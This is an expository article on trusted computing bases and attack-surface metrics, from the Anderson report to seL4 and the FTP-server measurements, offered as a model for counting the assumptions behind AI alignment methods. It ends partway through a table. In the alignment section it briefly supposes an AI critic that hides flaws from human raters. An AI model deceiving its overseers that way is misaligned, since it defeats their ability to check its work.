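# Trusted Computing Base Size and Attack Surface as Models for Counting the Assumptions of AI Alignment Methods

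## What it means to trust part of a system, and to count what is trusted

In computer security, a system's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, software and other parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. This policy is the set of rules on who may do what with the system and its data. The system's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can act on it or take data from it. Engineers use both as rough measures of exposure and, other things equal, prefer the design that requires them to trust less and gives an attacker fewer ways in.

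Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, compare methods in a similar way. They count the unproven assumptions that must hold for each method to be safe, and prefer the method with fewer.

### Trusted and trustworthy

"Trusted" has a technical sense in security that differs from the everyday one. Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, a set of university lecture notes, calls a component trusted if it could "violate our security goals" by misbehaving. He calls it trustworthy if there is good reason to expect it to behave as required. His example is root, the administrator account on a Unix computer. Root is trusted because whoever controls it can read, change or delete practically anything on the machine. Whether it is also trustworthy depends on who has the password. If a thief gets the password,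 root is still trusted but no longer trustworthy. A long list of trusted components is therefore a weakness in a system, because misbehavior by any one of them could violate its security goals.

The TCB is the set of components trusted for a given security goal. Suppose the goal is that only authorised users can log in to a computer remotely through SSH, a standard remote-login program. The SSH server is in the TCB because it decides who gets in. The operating system is also in the TCB because it could tamper with the SSH server's memory, as is the processor because it executes the instructions of both. A web browser on the same machine should be outside the TCB, provided the operating system prevents ordinary programs from interfering with the SSH server. Wagner's test for the boundary is that the TCB must be large enough that nothing outside it can violate security.

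The size of the TCB depends on the design. Wagner imagines an archive of government email from which nobody can later remove an embarrassing message. Every official's computer could save copies in a special directory. The TCB would then contain every copy of the email program, every operating system underneath and every administrator who could delete the directory. Alternatively, a printer in a locked room could print each message on a continuous roll of paper. The TCB would then contain the room's security and the printer, which must not run backwards and print over old messages. If a ratchet allows the paper to move only forwards, the printer is no longer part of the TCB.

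Replacing the printer with the ratchet is a clear improvement, but the list still has two items, the room and the ratchet. The ratchet is better because it is so simple that a person can look at it and see that it works. For software, people usually measure the size of a TCB in source lines of code (SLOC), which at least accounts for some parts being bigger than others.

### From the Anderson report to the Orange Book

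The idea that the trusted part should be small came out of a military problem. Early computers generally served one user at a time, so guards and locked doors could protect classified data. Time-sharing put several users' programs in memory together, with only the operating system to keep them apart, and the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances, or none, share a machine. According to *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), the first systematic investigations within the US military came from two panels, one under Willis Ware that reported in 1970 and one under James Anderson that reported in 1972.

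Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took the main threat to be a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the system. The operating systems of the time offered little defence. The hardware kept ordinary programs out of each other's memory, but on most machines it did not restrict the operating system, so any part of the operating system could reach any data. Every part therefore had to be correct, which in later terms means the whole operating system was in the trusted computing base (TCB). These systems ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson thought it "virtually impossible" to validate them.

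The common approach in those years was to hire people to break in and then repair the holes they found. Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a technical report for the US government's National Computer Security Center, called this "penetrate and patch". He objected that nobody can tell when the process is complete. If the testers stop finding flaws, the system may be sound, or they may have run out of skill or stamina.

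Anderson proposed a reference monitor instead. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user behind it has permission, and whether the permission covers that kind of use (reading only, for instance, or writing too). Any real implementation has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must invoke it on every access, including accesses by the operating system.
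3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests".

The third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to examine thoroughly, is needed because a monitor that nobody can alter or bypass could still make wrong decisions without anyone knowing. Anderson took "small enough" to mean that the monitor could be proved correct. He thought this was achievable because, on hardware that checks every memory reference against a table of permissions, most of the operating system can run with only the permissions of the user it is serving. Only the record of who may use what, the programs that maintain this record and the functions that manage the permission tables still need to be proved correct.

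In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement into general advice, which they called economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." The advice applies to any engineering, they wrote, but there is a special reason to apply it to protection mechanisms. Mistakes that let the wrong person in go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try to gain improper access. Finding these mistakes requires reading software line by line and physically examining hardware, which is feasible only if there isn't much of either. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the passage in the slides for a university security course, so it was still being taught four decades later.

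Saltzer and Schroeder presented economy of mechanism as a lesson of experience, noting that no complete method existed for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws. It was one of eight principles, and these can conflict. For example, separation of privilege calls for two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single breach of trust is enough to gain access, but a second lock makes the mechanism larger.

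The phrase "trusted computing base" was in use by the end of the decade. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, written at the research contractor MITRE, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". The US Department of Defense (1985) made the term official in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for grading computer systems by how far the military could rely on them to protect classified data. The standard is usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Its first edition appeared in August 1983, and the December 1985 edition replaced it. The government later abandoned the grading scheme, but its terms remained in use.

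In the Orange Book the TCB "contains all of the elements of the system responsible for supporting the security policy". The Department of Defense wanted a term that would also cover products without a small, separate security kernel (the usual name for an implementation of the reference monitor), where the TCB could be the entire system. Anderson had treated smallness as a condition that a mechanism either met or failed. Under the new definition every system has a TCB, good or bad, and one can ask how large it is and compare it with another system's. The Department of Defense wanted the TCB to be as simple as its functions allow, and warned that confidence in it becomes harder to justify as the amount of code grows.

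The grades, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. B2 required developers to divide the TCB into largely independent modules and to separate the elements critical to protection from the rest. B3 was the first grade that required developers to make the TCB small. They had to leave out modules not critical to protection and direct "significant system engineering" towards minimizing the TCB's complexity. The Department of Defense set no maximum number of lines of code. Evaluators instead checked the result indirectly, by testing the system, which could pass at B3 only if they found no design flaws and at most a few correctable implementation flaws.

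Class A1 required the same architecture as B3 but more evidence. Developers had to supply a formal model of the security policy, a mathematical proof about that model, and a formal specification of the TCB's design. They also had to show that the specification agreed with the model, using formal techniques where tools existed, but they could show informally that the code and hardware matched the specification. A1 therefore required less than what formal verification now commonly means, which is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its written specification, given stated assumptions.

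Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder, and the Orange Book all call for a small trusted part for much the same reason: people can examine a small thing completely. None of them offers small size as a substitute for that examination.

### The second count: ways in

TCB size measures how much must work correctly, but not how an attacker might reach it. Anderson had already noted the "large number of places" where a malicious user could attack an operating system, chiefly its input and output interface and the services it offered to programs. Such places are now collectively called the attack surface, and researchers have since defined it formally so that it can be measured. On an ordinary computer, it includes open network ports, login prompts and the files that programs accept from strangers. One count can rise while the other falls. For an electronic version of the email archive, Wagner suggests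 configuring the network so that other machines can reach only the archiving service. An attacker then has fewer ways in, but the packet firewall that blocks the others becomes part of the TCB.

### Safety arguments and their assumptions

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers need such methods because a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, not from code written line by line, and the result may not be what anyone wanted.

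One widely used method is training on human ratings. The system produces answers, people rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The reasoning for expecting this to produce a safe system is roughly that raters give low marks to bad behaviour, training makes behaviour with low marks rarer, and the improvement carries over to situations no rater saw. A chain of reasoning meant to show why a system will not cause the harm in question is called a safety argument.

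The argument's first link requires raters to recognise bad behaviour. They probably can for a short answer to a simple question. But suppose the system writes a long program with a subtle security hole, and the raters see only that the program runs. They give it high marks, and training makes programs of that kind more likely. The raters are a trusted component in the sense above because the argument fails if they fail, whether or not they are trustworthy. Their ability to spot bad behaviour is an unverified assumption until someone has proved it or adequately tested it for the work at hand. The number of such assumptions in a safety argument is its assumption count.

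One could rank alignment methods this way by writing out the safety argument for each, removing the statements that someone has proved or adequately tested, and preferring the method with the fewest statements left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has argued for a preference of this general kind.

The resemblance to a TCB is fairly close, because every entry in a TCB amounts to an assumption that some part works correctly. Some entries are hard to describe in any other way. Wagner points out that when a company puts a firewall at the edge of its network, it assumes that all outside connections pass through the firewall, so the network's layout belongs to the TCB too. Even the Orange Book's proofs were conditional. The Department of Defense asked for a proof that a system starting in a secure state would stay secure if all the model's assumptions held.

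Counting what is trusted is a practice developed for code, and it may not carry over to arguments about AI systems. Two engineers who agree on where a TCB ends and what counts as a line will get the same number of lines, but an assumption is a sentence, and its author decides how much to put into it. "The raters can recognise bad behaviour" is one assumption, or four if the author lists computer code, medical advice, legal documents and long conversations separately. Another difficulty is that a change to a method can replace one assumption with another. Suppose the developer gives the raters a second AI system that points out flaws. The argument no longer assumes that the raters can find the flaws unaided, but it now assumes that the second system doesn't hide any. The count is the same, and whether the method has become safer depends on which of the two assumptions is easier to check.

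## The case for keeping the trusted part small

All large programs contain mistakes, and longer programs contain more of them. Since a mistake in the TCB can defeat the security of the whole system, a designer should put as little code there as possible and, as Anderson urged, keep it small enough to check completely.

### More code, more flaws

Estimates of how many flaws programmers leave behind vary a good deal. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, cite one estimate of 6 flaws per thousand lines of code on average, with 0.5 to 1 in the best software, and another of 1 to 3. They doubt that a kernel, the core of an operating system, comes near the low end, because kernel code is unusually complex. But suppose it does, and apply the most optimistic figure of 0.5 to the 26 million lines that Linux had at the time and to a kernel of 10,000 lines:

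- Linux: 26,000,000 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 13,000 flaws
- Small kernel: 10,000 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 5 flaws

The figure of 13,000 indicates scale rather than the number of ways to break in. Much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have, so that computer runs only part of the code. Few flaws are serious, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the number of critical exploits for Linux at about ten a year.

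The calculation also assumes that large and small programs have the same density of flaws, which may be wrong. *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation* (Murray, Milos and Hand, 2008) mentions an older study that found fewer errors per line in larger modules. If kernels followed the same pattern, the gap would be narrower than 13,000 to 5. To close it completely, though, Linux would need 1/2,600 as many flaws per line as the small kernel.

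### Where a flaw does the most damage

Processors run code in at least two modes. Code in privileged mode controls the hardware and can read or change anything in memory, while code in user mode can access only what the kernel allows. Linux, Windows and macOS have monolithic kernels, in which file systems, networking and device drivers all run in privileged mode. The TCB of every application on these systems therefore includes the whole kernel.

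For example, one Linux driver, for peripherals that connect over Wi-Fi, was trusted like the rest of the kernel, though few people would think of it as part of the machine's defences. An attacker could send it a specially made packet that caused a subtraction to give a negative result. The driver then treated that result as a very large number and tried to copy that much of the attacker's data into memory. This could crash the machine, and might let the attacker run any code with the full powers of the kernel.

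A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions in privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as separate programs, and the kernel gives each of them its own memory and only the access it needs. Biggs and colleagues point out that on a well-designed microkernel system, the same faulty driver could do little more than exchange messages with the Wi-Fi program and with applications that use the peripheral, so an attacker who took it over would gain only those powers.

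The traditional objection to microkernels was speed. When an application requests a service from a monolithic kernel, the processor switches mode twice. With a microkernel, it switches mode four times and also switches from the application to the service program and back. Microkernels of the 1980s were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on an operating system built on one. In 1993 a microkernel called L4 showed that the design could be fast. A round trip between two programs on L4 typically takes 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond and far less than the work most services do. L4 kernels have also stayed small, growing from 6,000 to 9,000 lines in twenty years.

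### Listing everything that could betray an application

An engineer measures a TCB by listing its components for a particular application and security goal, then adding up their lines of code. Murray and colleagues count only the components that an application trusts not to violate its security, which is a shorter list than everything it depends on. For example, an application may depend on some code to load it from disk, but that code is not counted if it cannot read the application's secrets or alter the application.

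For a study of past Linux vulnerabilities, Biggs and colleagues imagined a security-critical application that needs a network connection, stored files and a display. On Linux, the application's TCB includes the whole kernel, regardless of which services it uses. On a microkernel system, the TCB includes the microkernel and the programs that provide those three services, but the application can reduce its dependence on some of them. For example, if it encrypts and signs everything it sends, a hijacked network program cannot read the messages or alter them unnoticed, though it can still discard them all. The network program therefore belongs in the TCB if the goal includes keeping the application available, but not otherwise.

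The list can turn out much longer than people expect, as it did for Xen. Xen is a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath ordinary operating systems and divides one computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. At about 100,000 lines it is small next to Linux, and people gave its size as a reason to trust it. Murray and colleagues listed what could betray a customer's virtual machine on a computer running Xen:

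- the hypervisor, which can read all memory;
- the kernel of the management virtual machine (Dom0), a full copy of Linux to which Xen gives special powers;
- the domain builder, a program in Dom0 that creates new virtual machines and writes to their memory as it does so;
- the management software that contains the domain builder, and the interpreter for the Python language that runs it;
- every other program that the administrator runs in Dom0 with administrator privileges, because these programs can get the same access to a customer's memory.

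The last item has no fixed size, so neither does the TCB. That item also means that customers must trust the administrator. Without anything in the system malfunctioning, the administrator could wait until a customer's virtual machine had decrypted a secret, start a program that searches the machine's memory, and copy the secret out.

Systems that do the same job can have trusted parts of very different sizes. *JVM TCB* (2002), a Princeton technical report, measures several Java virtual machines, the programs that run Java software. The trusted part, defined as the code in which a bug could open a security hole, ranged from 36,000 to 229,000 lines. In every system, it excluded one large component, the compiler that translates Java source code into an intermediate form called byte code, because the virtual machine checks the byte code before running it and rejects anything dangerous that a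 bad compiler produces.

### Three ways to shrink the base

One way to keep the trusted part small is to extract the security-critical code from an existing application. In *Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006), Singaravelu and colleagues did this for an online-shopping client, a gateway for a virtual private network and the digital-signature function of an email program. The extracted code, which they called an AppCore, runs as a trusted program on a small system base, while the rest of the application runs on an ordinary operating system inside an untrusted virtual machine. In the email program, the code that signs messages needs protection, while the code that displays folders can stay in the virtual machine.

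The original applications had a few hundred thousand lines of code each and ran on millions of lines of system software. The AppCores had tens of thousands of lines, ran on about a hundred thousand lines of system software, and were a few percent slower.

Murray and colleagues broke up Xen's privileged management system, Dom0, without changing the applications, an approach they called disaggregation. They moved the domain builder out of Dom0 into a small, separate virtual machine, which runs a minimal operating system with no file system and no drivers for physical devices. They then stopped ordinary programs in Dom0 from reading other virtual machines' memory. These changes removed about 1.1 million lines of code from the trusted computing base, most of them in Python and the standard C library, and added fewer than 10,000.

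The Dom0 kernel stayed in the TCB, with its 1.5 million lines and up to 2.4 million more of drivers, because many hardware devices can write directly to any part of memory, and a faulty driver could use its device to bypass the hypervisor. The components add up to a TCB of at most 5.1 million lines before the change and 4.0 million after it, a reduction of only about a fifth. The more important gain is that the TCB now has a definite limit and no longer includes whatever the administrator chooses to run.

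Murray and colleagues considered three places to draw the boundary around the domain builder and chose the one that put the most code inside the trusted base. The smallest version would have contained only two operations, one that gives access to another virtual machine's memory and one that sets its processor state. These operations are so flexible that the code checking each request would have been almost as complex as the code left outside, and a mistake in checking code is especially likely to let an attacker in. The larger version has a single entry point, where requests need little checking.

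A third approach is to leave the large, flawed software as it is and run it in separate compartments. Qubes, a desktop operating system built on Xen, does this, and writers on AI alignment have since debated it as a model for their field. A Qubes user might do banking in one virtual machine, browse casually in another, and open a suspicious attachment in a third that the system deletes afterwards. The network card has its own virtual machine, and a hardware unit called an IOMMU limits the memory the card can reach. Murray and colleagues had identified the IOMMU as the hardware they needed to move drivers out of the TCB.

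Qubes limits how far an attacker can get with a flaw in one virtual machine. It doesn't reduce the amount of code on the computer, and probably increases it, since most of the virtual machines contain a complete operating system. If a malicious web page takes over the virtual machine used for browsing, the attacker can steal the passwords stored there, just as on an ordinary computer. To reach the banking files, the attacker must also compromise Xen or the management virtual machine, which has no network connection. The TCB is therefore much smaller for keeping browsing separate from banking, but no smaller for protecting the browser from the web.

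The table below compares the designs for which line counts exist, again assuming 0.5 flaws per thousand lines. The entries are not fully comparable, because those for Xen leave out the customer's operating system, and the one for seL4, a microkernel in the L4 family, leaves out the services that run on top of it.

| Design | Lines in the trusted part | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 26 million | 13,000 |
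| Xen before disaggregation | up to 5.1 million | up to 2,550 |
| Xen after disaggregation | up to 4.0 million | up to 2,000 |
| AppCore with its system software | 100,000 plus tens of thousands | roughly 60 to 100 |
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 to 12,000 | 5 or 6 |

The services need not add much code to the TCB. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 for devices such as payment terminals, in which most components have fewer than 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. An application that relied on the kernel and twenty components of 500 lines each would have a TCB of a little over 20,000 lines.

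### seL4, a kernel small enough to prove

Five flaws may still be too many, because an attacker needs only one that works. Heiser, one of seL4's developers and a strong advocate of microkernels, concedes that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. This is to be expected, since such kernels typically have tens of thousands of lines of code, which implies five to fifty flaws in each even at the optimistic flaw density. Eliminating those last flaws takes formal verification, and seL4 was the first operating-system kernel to have it.

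Its designers allowed nothing into the kernel that could work outside it. The kernel lets programs call and signal one another, controls which memory each can see, shares out processor time, passes on signals from the hardware, and does little else. When the system starts, the kernel sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself and hands the rest to the first program, which decides how to divide it. If a program later asks for something that needs kernel memory, such as a new thread, it must supply that memory from its own share. The kernel therefore doesn't need the usual code for deciding how much memory each program gets, and no program can make the kernel run out of memory.

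The central proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. This proof would not rule out one program reading another's data if the specification allowed it, so the developers also proved that a kernel that meets the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The proofs about the C code still left the developers trusting the compiler, which turns that code into the binary instructions the processor runs. Their compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs. The developers therefore use separate tools to prove that the binary code it produced has the meaning that the other proofs assume for the C code. As in the Java systems, checking the compiler's output means they don't have to trust the compiler or prove it correct.

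If the proof's assumptions about things like the hardware and start-up code are true, seL4 cannot crash or write past the end of an array, and an attacker cannot take control of it by the usual methods. So far, the proof covers only versions that run on a single processor core.

The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools. It had 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

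Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Linux has about 3,000 times as much code as the part of seL4 covered by the first proof. If its specification were also 3,000 times as large, the proof would take about nine million times the effort, or roughly 100 million person-years. Even if effort grew only in proportion to code, it would take more than 30,000 person-years. These extrapolations are crude, but they show why nobody has tried to produce such a proof for Linux.

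Dividing a program into modules reduces verification effort in theory. If the effort is proportional to *n*² for a specification of size *n*, then splitting it into *k* equal modules gives *k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, so ten modules would need a tenth of the work. In practice, engineers must also specify how the modules fit together. A minimal kernel is also hard to split, because its few functions depend heavily on one another. The programs that run on top of it are better candidates, because the kernel keeps them apart and engineers can verify each one separately. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

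Heiser writes that the proof takes the kernel "out of the TCB", because nobody has to trust what has been proved. In Wagner's terms, the kernel is still trusted, and so still in the TCB, but the proof is a very good reason to believe it is also trustworthy. Heiser's usage is closer to the assumption count for alignment methods, which leaves out proved statements.

seL4 is in practical use, including in electric cars on sale since 2024. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, the US defence research agency DARPA invited attendees to break into a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded, though a single contest is weak evidence. The kernel's smallness also has a cost. Because it comes with no file system, no networking and no drivers, whoever uses it must build or find all of these. Most successful projects have needed help from seL4's creators or have hired several graduates of their university.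 Systems such as LionsOS exist partly to remove this obstacle.

### AI and the price of excess code

The case for small trusted bases is half a century old, but AI systems that find software flaws have made it more urgent. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes Dino Dai Zovi, head of security at the payments company Adyen, on this point. If AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities, he argues, then excess attack surface has become "10-100x more of a liability", so defenders should prioritize reducing both attack surface and trusted computing bases. Dai Zovi's (2026) conference talk, *Let's Get Physical*, discussed the related idea that security needs a basis in hardware to survive AI.

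The factor of 10 to 100 is assumed rather than measured, but an example shows its effect. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding and exploiting any given flaw in a year. A system with 13,000 flaws has about a 12 percent chance of at least one break-in that year, and a system with 5 flaws has a 0.005 percent chance. If attackers become a hundred times better, a break-in at the larger system is practically certain, while the chance for the smaller one is still only 0.5 percent. As Unmitigated Risk puts it, the principles haven't changed. Companies could once put off removing excess code because it was unlikely to matter on any particular day.

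However, defenders can use the same tools, which weakens the claim that nobody can audit a large body of code. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla has since fixed. The newsletter Resilient Cyber advises caution about the figure because Mozilla's security advisory of the same day has only 41 CVE entries, although one entry can cover several bugs. Even the lower number suggests that AI could help defenders remove many flaws from a program too large for people to read in full.

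Finding a flaw protects nobody until users have installed the fix. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) points out that anyone can find more bugs by spending more on AI, but that this does not make organisations install patches faster. Fixing known bugs also leaves in place the attack surface that produced them. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers to concentrate on old software in which defenders can find flaws but cannot reliably repair them. ekr (2026), a July working draft on AI security policy, judges that the balance seems to favour attackers for now. Dai Zovi's advice is therefore most compelling for software that its owners can't update quickly, such as the code in industrial equipment. A large trusted base is less of a problem in a browser that updates itself within days, provided its developers find the flaws before attackers do.

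## The case for counting the ways in

The owner of an industrial controller may wait years for a software fix, but can often disconnect the controller from the internet in an afternoon. This closes a way in, whether or not there is a flaw behind it. The case for measuring attack surface is that a program's developers can list the places where an outsider can act on it, even though nobody can list its undiscovered flaws.

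Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, argued for counting "attack opportunities", the features of a running system that attackers are likely to use, over two measures that were already common. The first, the number of bugs that developers have found or fixed, leaves out undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and treats a harmless bug like a disastrous one. The second, the number of times a product appears in public vulnerability reports, ignores how each copy is set up, including whether the owner has installed the patch or switched off the faulty feature, and whether the program runs with administrator powers. Counting attack opportunities requires no knowledge of flaws, and the count changes when an administrator changes a setting.

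### Howard's score for Windows

Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, had introduced the idea informally earlier the same year. He listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers had often used against Windows and combined them into a score, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ). Pincus and Wing added three more, all concerned with scripts and small programs embedded in web pages and email. Despite its name, the RASQ is a weighted sum. Each instance of a feature adds its weight to the total:

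| Feature | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|
| Network socket with a service listening on it | 1.0 |
| Handler that other machines can call remotely | 0.9 |
| Named pipe (a channel between programs) | 0.8 |
| Pipe or shared directory open to anonymous connections | 0.9 |
| Service (a background program) | 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
| Web-server handler or filter | 1.0 |
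| Web page generated by a program | 0.6 |
| Web directory from which programs can run | 1.0 |
| User account | 0.7, plus 0.9 if it has administrator powers, plus 0.9 if it is the guest account |
| File, registry key or shared directory that gives everyone full control | 0.7, 0.4 or 0.9 respectively |
| VBScript, JScript or ActiveX | 1.0 for each of two programs (Internet Explorer and Outlook Express) that runs it |

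A service that starts by default and runs as administrator therefore contributes 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 points. If it stays installed but no longer starts by default or runs as administrator, it contributes 0.4.

Windows NT 4.0 scored 598.3 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, installed. Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, scored 342.2. Howard and colleagues then followed Microsoft's security checklists for each system, disabling services, deleting unnecessary accounts and tightening permissions. The scores fell 34 percent to 395.4 and 11 percent to 305.1. They published the other results only as a bar chart, which shows a far lower score for Windows NT 4.0 without IIS. Windows Server 2003 had the lowest score, and installing IIS on it made little difference.

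These results matched what administrators had seen. The Code Red and Nimda worms were a much greater danger to Windows NT machines with IIS than to those without it, and Code Red did not affect machines set up according to the checklists. Many Windows 2000 users whose machines were infected, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running IIS.

The agreement is weak evidence for the score, though, because Howard chose the features by looking at past attacks on Windows, so the score will tend to be high for the configurations those attacks hit. Howard and Pincus also worked for Microsoft, whose newest product did best, although the three wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions about Windows Server 2003.

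Howard and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The total adds up things with different units, such as sockets and accounts. If one system has 50 instances of one feature and none of another, and a second system has the reverse, their totals can be equal even though they are open to quite different attacks. Howard and colleagues therefore advised comparing systems feature by feature, and only systems of the same kind. They called comparing a score for Windows with one for Linux "a big mistake". The score also reflects only the present settings, so a low score will rise if the owner turns features back on.

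### Targets, channels and rights

Howard's list applied only to Windows, so Howard and colleagues looked for a more general description. They divided the attack surface into three dimensions:

- **Targets and enablers.** A target is a program or piece of data that the attacker wants to control, and an enabler is any other that the attacker uses on the way.
- **Channels and protocols.** Channels are the connections through which the attacker reaches the target, and protocols are the rules for exchanging information over them.
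- **Access rights.** These determine who may do what with each program, piece of data and channel.

One of their examples is a flaw that Microsoft announced in February 2002. The Windows component that displays web pages failed to check the length of objects embedded in them. An object longer than 512 bytes could make the component run an attacker's code with all the user's rights. The attacker could place the object on a website and wait for someone to visit, in which case the browser was an enabler and the web connection was the channel. The attacker could also send it by email, with the mail program as the enabler. The component was the target in both cases. A bug count would include this flaw only once, but an administrator who blocked only the malicious website would have left the email route open.

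Howard and colleagues did not claim these were the right or only dimensions, and they left open how to combine them into a measurement.

### From a list to a definition

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe trying Howard's method on Linux. From public vulnerability bulletins, they identified 14 kinds of feature that attackers had used. They had no systematic way to choose weights, so they counted the instances of each kind in four versions of Linux. Debian had a smaller measured surface than Red Hat, as its reputation suggested. But the method required an expert who knew the history of attacks, and it could not be applied to a new kind of program with no such history.

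Their replacement starts from the system's design. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) set out this model in full in an earlier report, also called *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*. They model the system as an input/output automaton, an abstract machine that moves from one state to another by performing actions. Its environment triggers the input actions, and the machine performs output and internal actions by itself. The actions stand for the system's methods, which are named pieces of code that each do one job. The environment consists of a user (the attacker), a store of shared data, and any other systems present. When one machine performs an output action, every machine with an input action of the same name performs it at the same moment, which is how data passes between them.

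The model contains four kinds of thing that an attacker can use:

- **Entry points** are methods that receive data from outside, directly or through another method. If one method of a web server accepts a password and passes it to a second method for checking, both are entry points.
- **Exit points** are methods that send data out, directly or indirectly, such as one that writes to a log file.
- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
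- **Untrusted data items** are lasting items, such as files, cookies and database records, that the system reads or writes and the attacker can also get at.

The attack surface is the triple (*M*, *C*, *I*), where *M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* the set of channels and *I* the set of untrusted data items.

Some openings are more useful to an attacker than others, so Manadhata and Wing weight each one by the ratio of its damage potential to the effort of using it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's depends on its protocol, and a data item's on its type (a file can contain a program, but a registry entry cannot). For all three, effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. Suppose the analyst assigns 5 to root privilege, 3 to the effort of getting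 an ordinary login and 1 to the effort of connecting without one. A method that runs as root then has a weight of 5/1 = 5 if anyone can reach it, and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 if it requires a login.

With der(*x*) for the damage potential–effort ratio of *x*, the measurement is:

( Σ der(*m*) for all *m* in *M*,  Σ der(*c*) for all *c* in *C*,  Σ der(*d*) for all *d* in *I* )

The result is three separate sums, which avoids adding sockets to files and lets an administrator look at whichever dimension matters most for a particular machine.

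The formula resembles a standard risk calculation, which multiplies the probability of each bad event by its consequences and adds up the products. The ratio represents the consequences. The probability would be the chance that a given method contains an exploitable flaw, which nobody knows how to estimate well. Manadhata and colleagues therefore assume that every method has such a flaw and set the probability to 1. This is cautious, but it means that a method with a complete proof of correctness adds as much to the score as one written carelessly.

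Adding up ratios can also give odd results. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores higher than a system with one entry point of weight 999, although Manadhata and colleagues concede that the first is intuitively more secure. They reply that the metric is meant for similar systems, whose weights should not differ so much.

### What the model proves

In the model, system *A*'s attack surface is larger than system *B*'s if it contains every method, channel and data item in *B*'s, and at least one more. Manadhata and colleagues prove that, everything else being equal, the potential attacks on *A* then include all those on *B* and at least one other.

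The proof is that *A* has every opening *B* has, so any sequence of actions that can take place between *B* and its environment can also take place with *A*. At least one sequence uses *A*'s extra opening, so it can't take place with *B*.

In the theorem, a "potential attack" is any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system, and most of these sequences are ordinary use. The theorem therefore shows that more openings allow more kinds of interaction, not that more attacks will succeed. It also applies only when everything else is equal. Suppose a new version of a program adds a login screen. The code that reads the password is a new entry point, so the new surface contains the old one. But the theorem doesn't apply, because many other methods now require a password, and the new version may well be safer.

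A companion theorem covers two systems with identical openings, some of which are more damaging or easier to use in *A* than in *B*. Manadhata and colleagues prove only that every potential attack on *B* is also a potential attack on *A*, so the two systems may have exactly the same potential attacks.

If neither surface contains the other, the attack surface model can't be used to prove which system has more potential attacks. For example, if one server opens an extra socket and another reads an extra file, neither surface contains the other, and this would still be true if the first opened fifty extra sockets. Similarly, inclusion can order two safety arguments for AI only when one assumes everything the other does and more. For all other pairs of systems or arguments, the comparison depends on weights the analyst chooses.

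### Two FTP servers

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied the metric to ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, two free programs for transferring files to and from a server. ProFTPD has 28,000 lines of code and Wu-FTPD has 26,000, so counting lines would slightly favour Wu-FTPD.

The researchers counted a method as an entry or exit point if it called certain C library functions, such as the one that reads from a file. They left out indirect entry and exit points because they found no tool that could trace data from one method to the next, so the true surfaces are larger than the measured ones. They identified the channels and files by watching the programs run.

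Some of ProFTPD's methods run as a special user, proftpd, which can read every file on the server. The researchers rated this user's privilege at 4, between root at 5 and an ordinary user at 3. In the table below, "no account" covers connecting without logging in, anonymously, or as a guest, which they treated as equally easy.

| Method runs as | Attacker needs | Weight | ProFTPD methods | Wu-FTPD methods |
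|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | root access | 5/5 | 16 | 0 |
| root | ordinary login | 5/3 | 25 | 11 |
| root | no account | 5/1 | 27 | 39 |
| proftpd | ordinary login | 4/3 | 10 | 0 |
| proftpd | no account | 4/1 | 29 | 0 |
| ordinary user | ordinary login | 3/3 | 0 | 14 |
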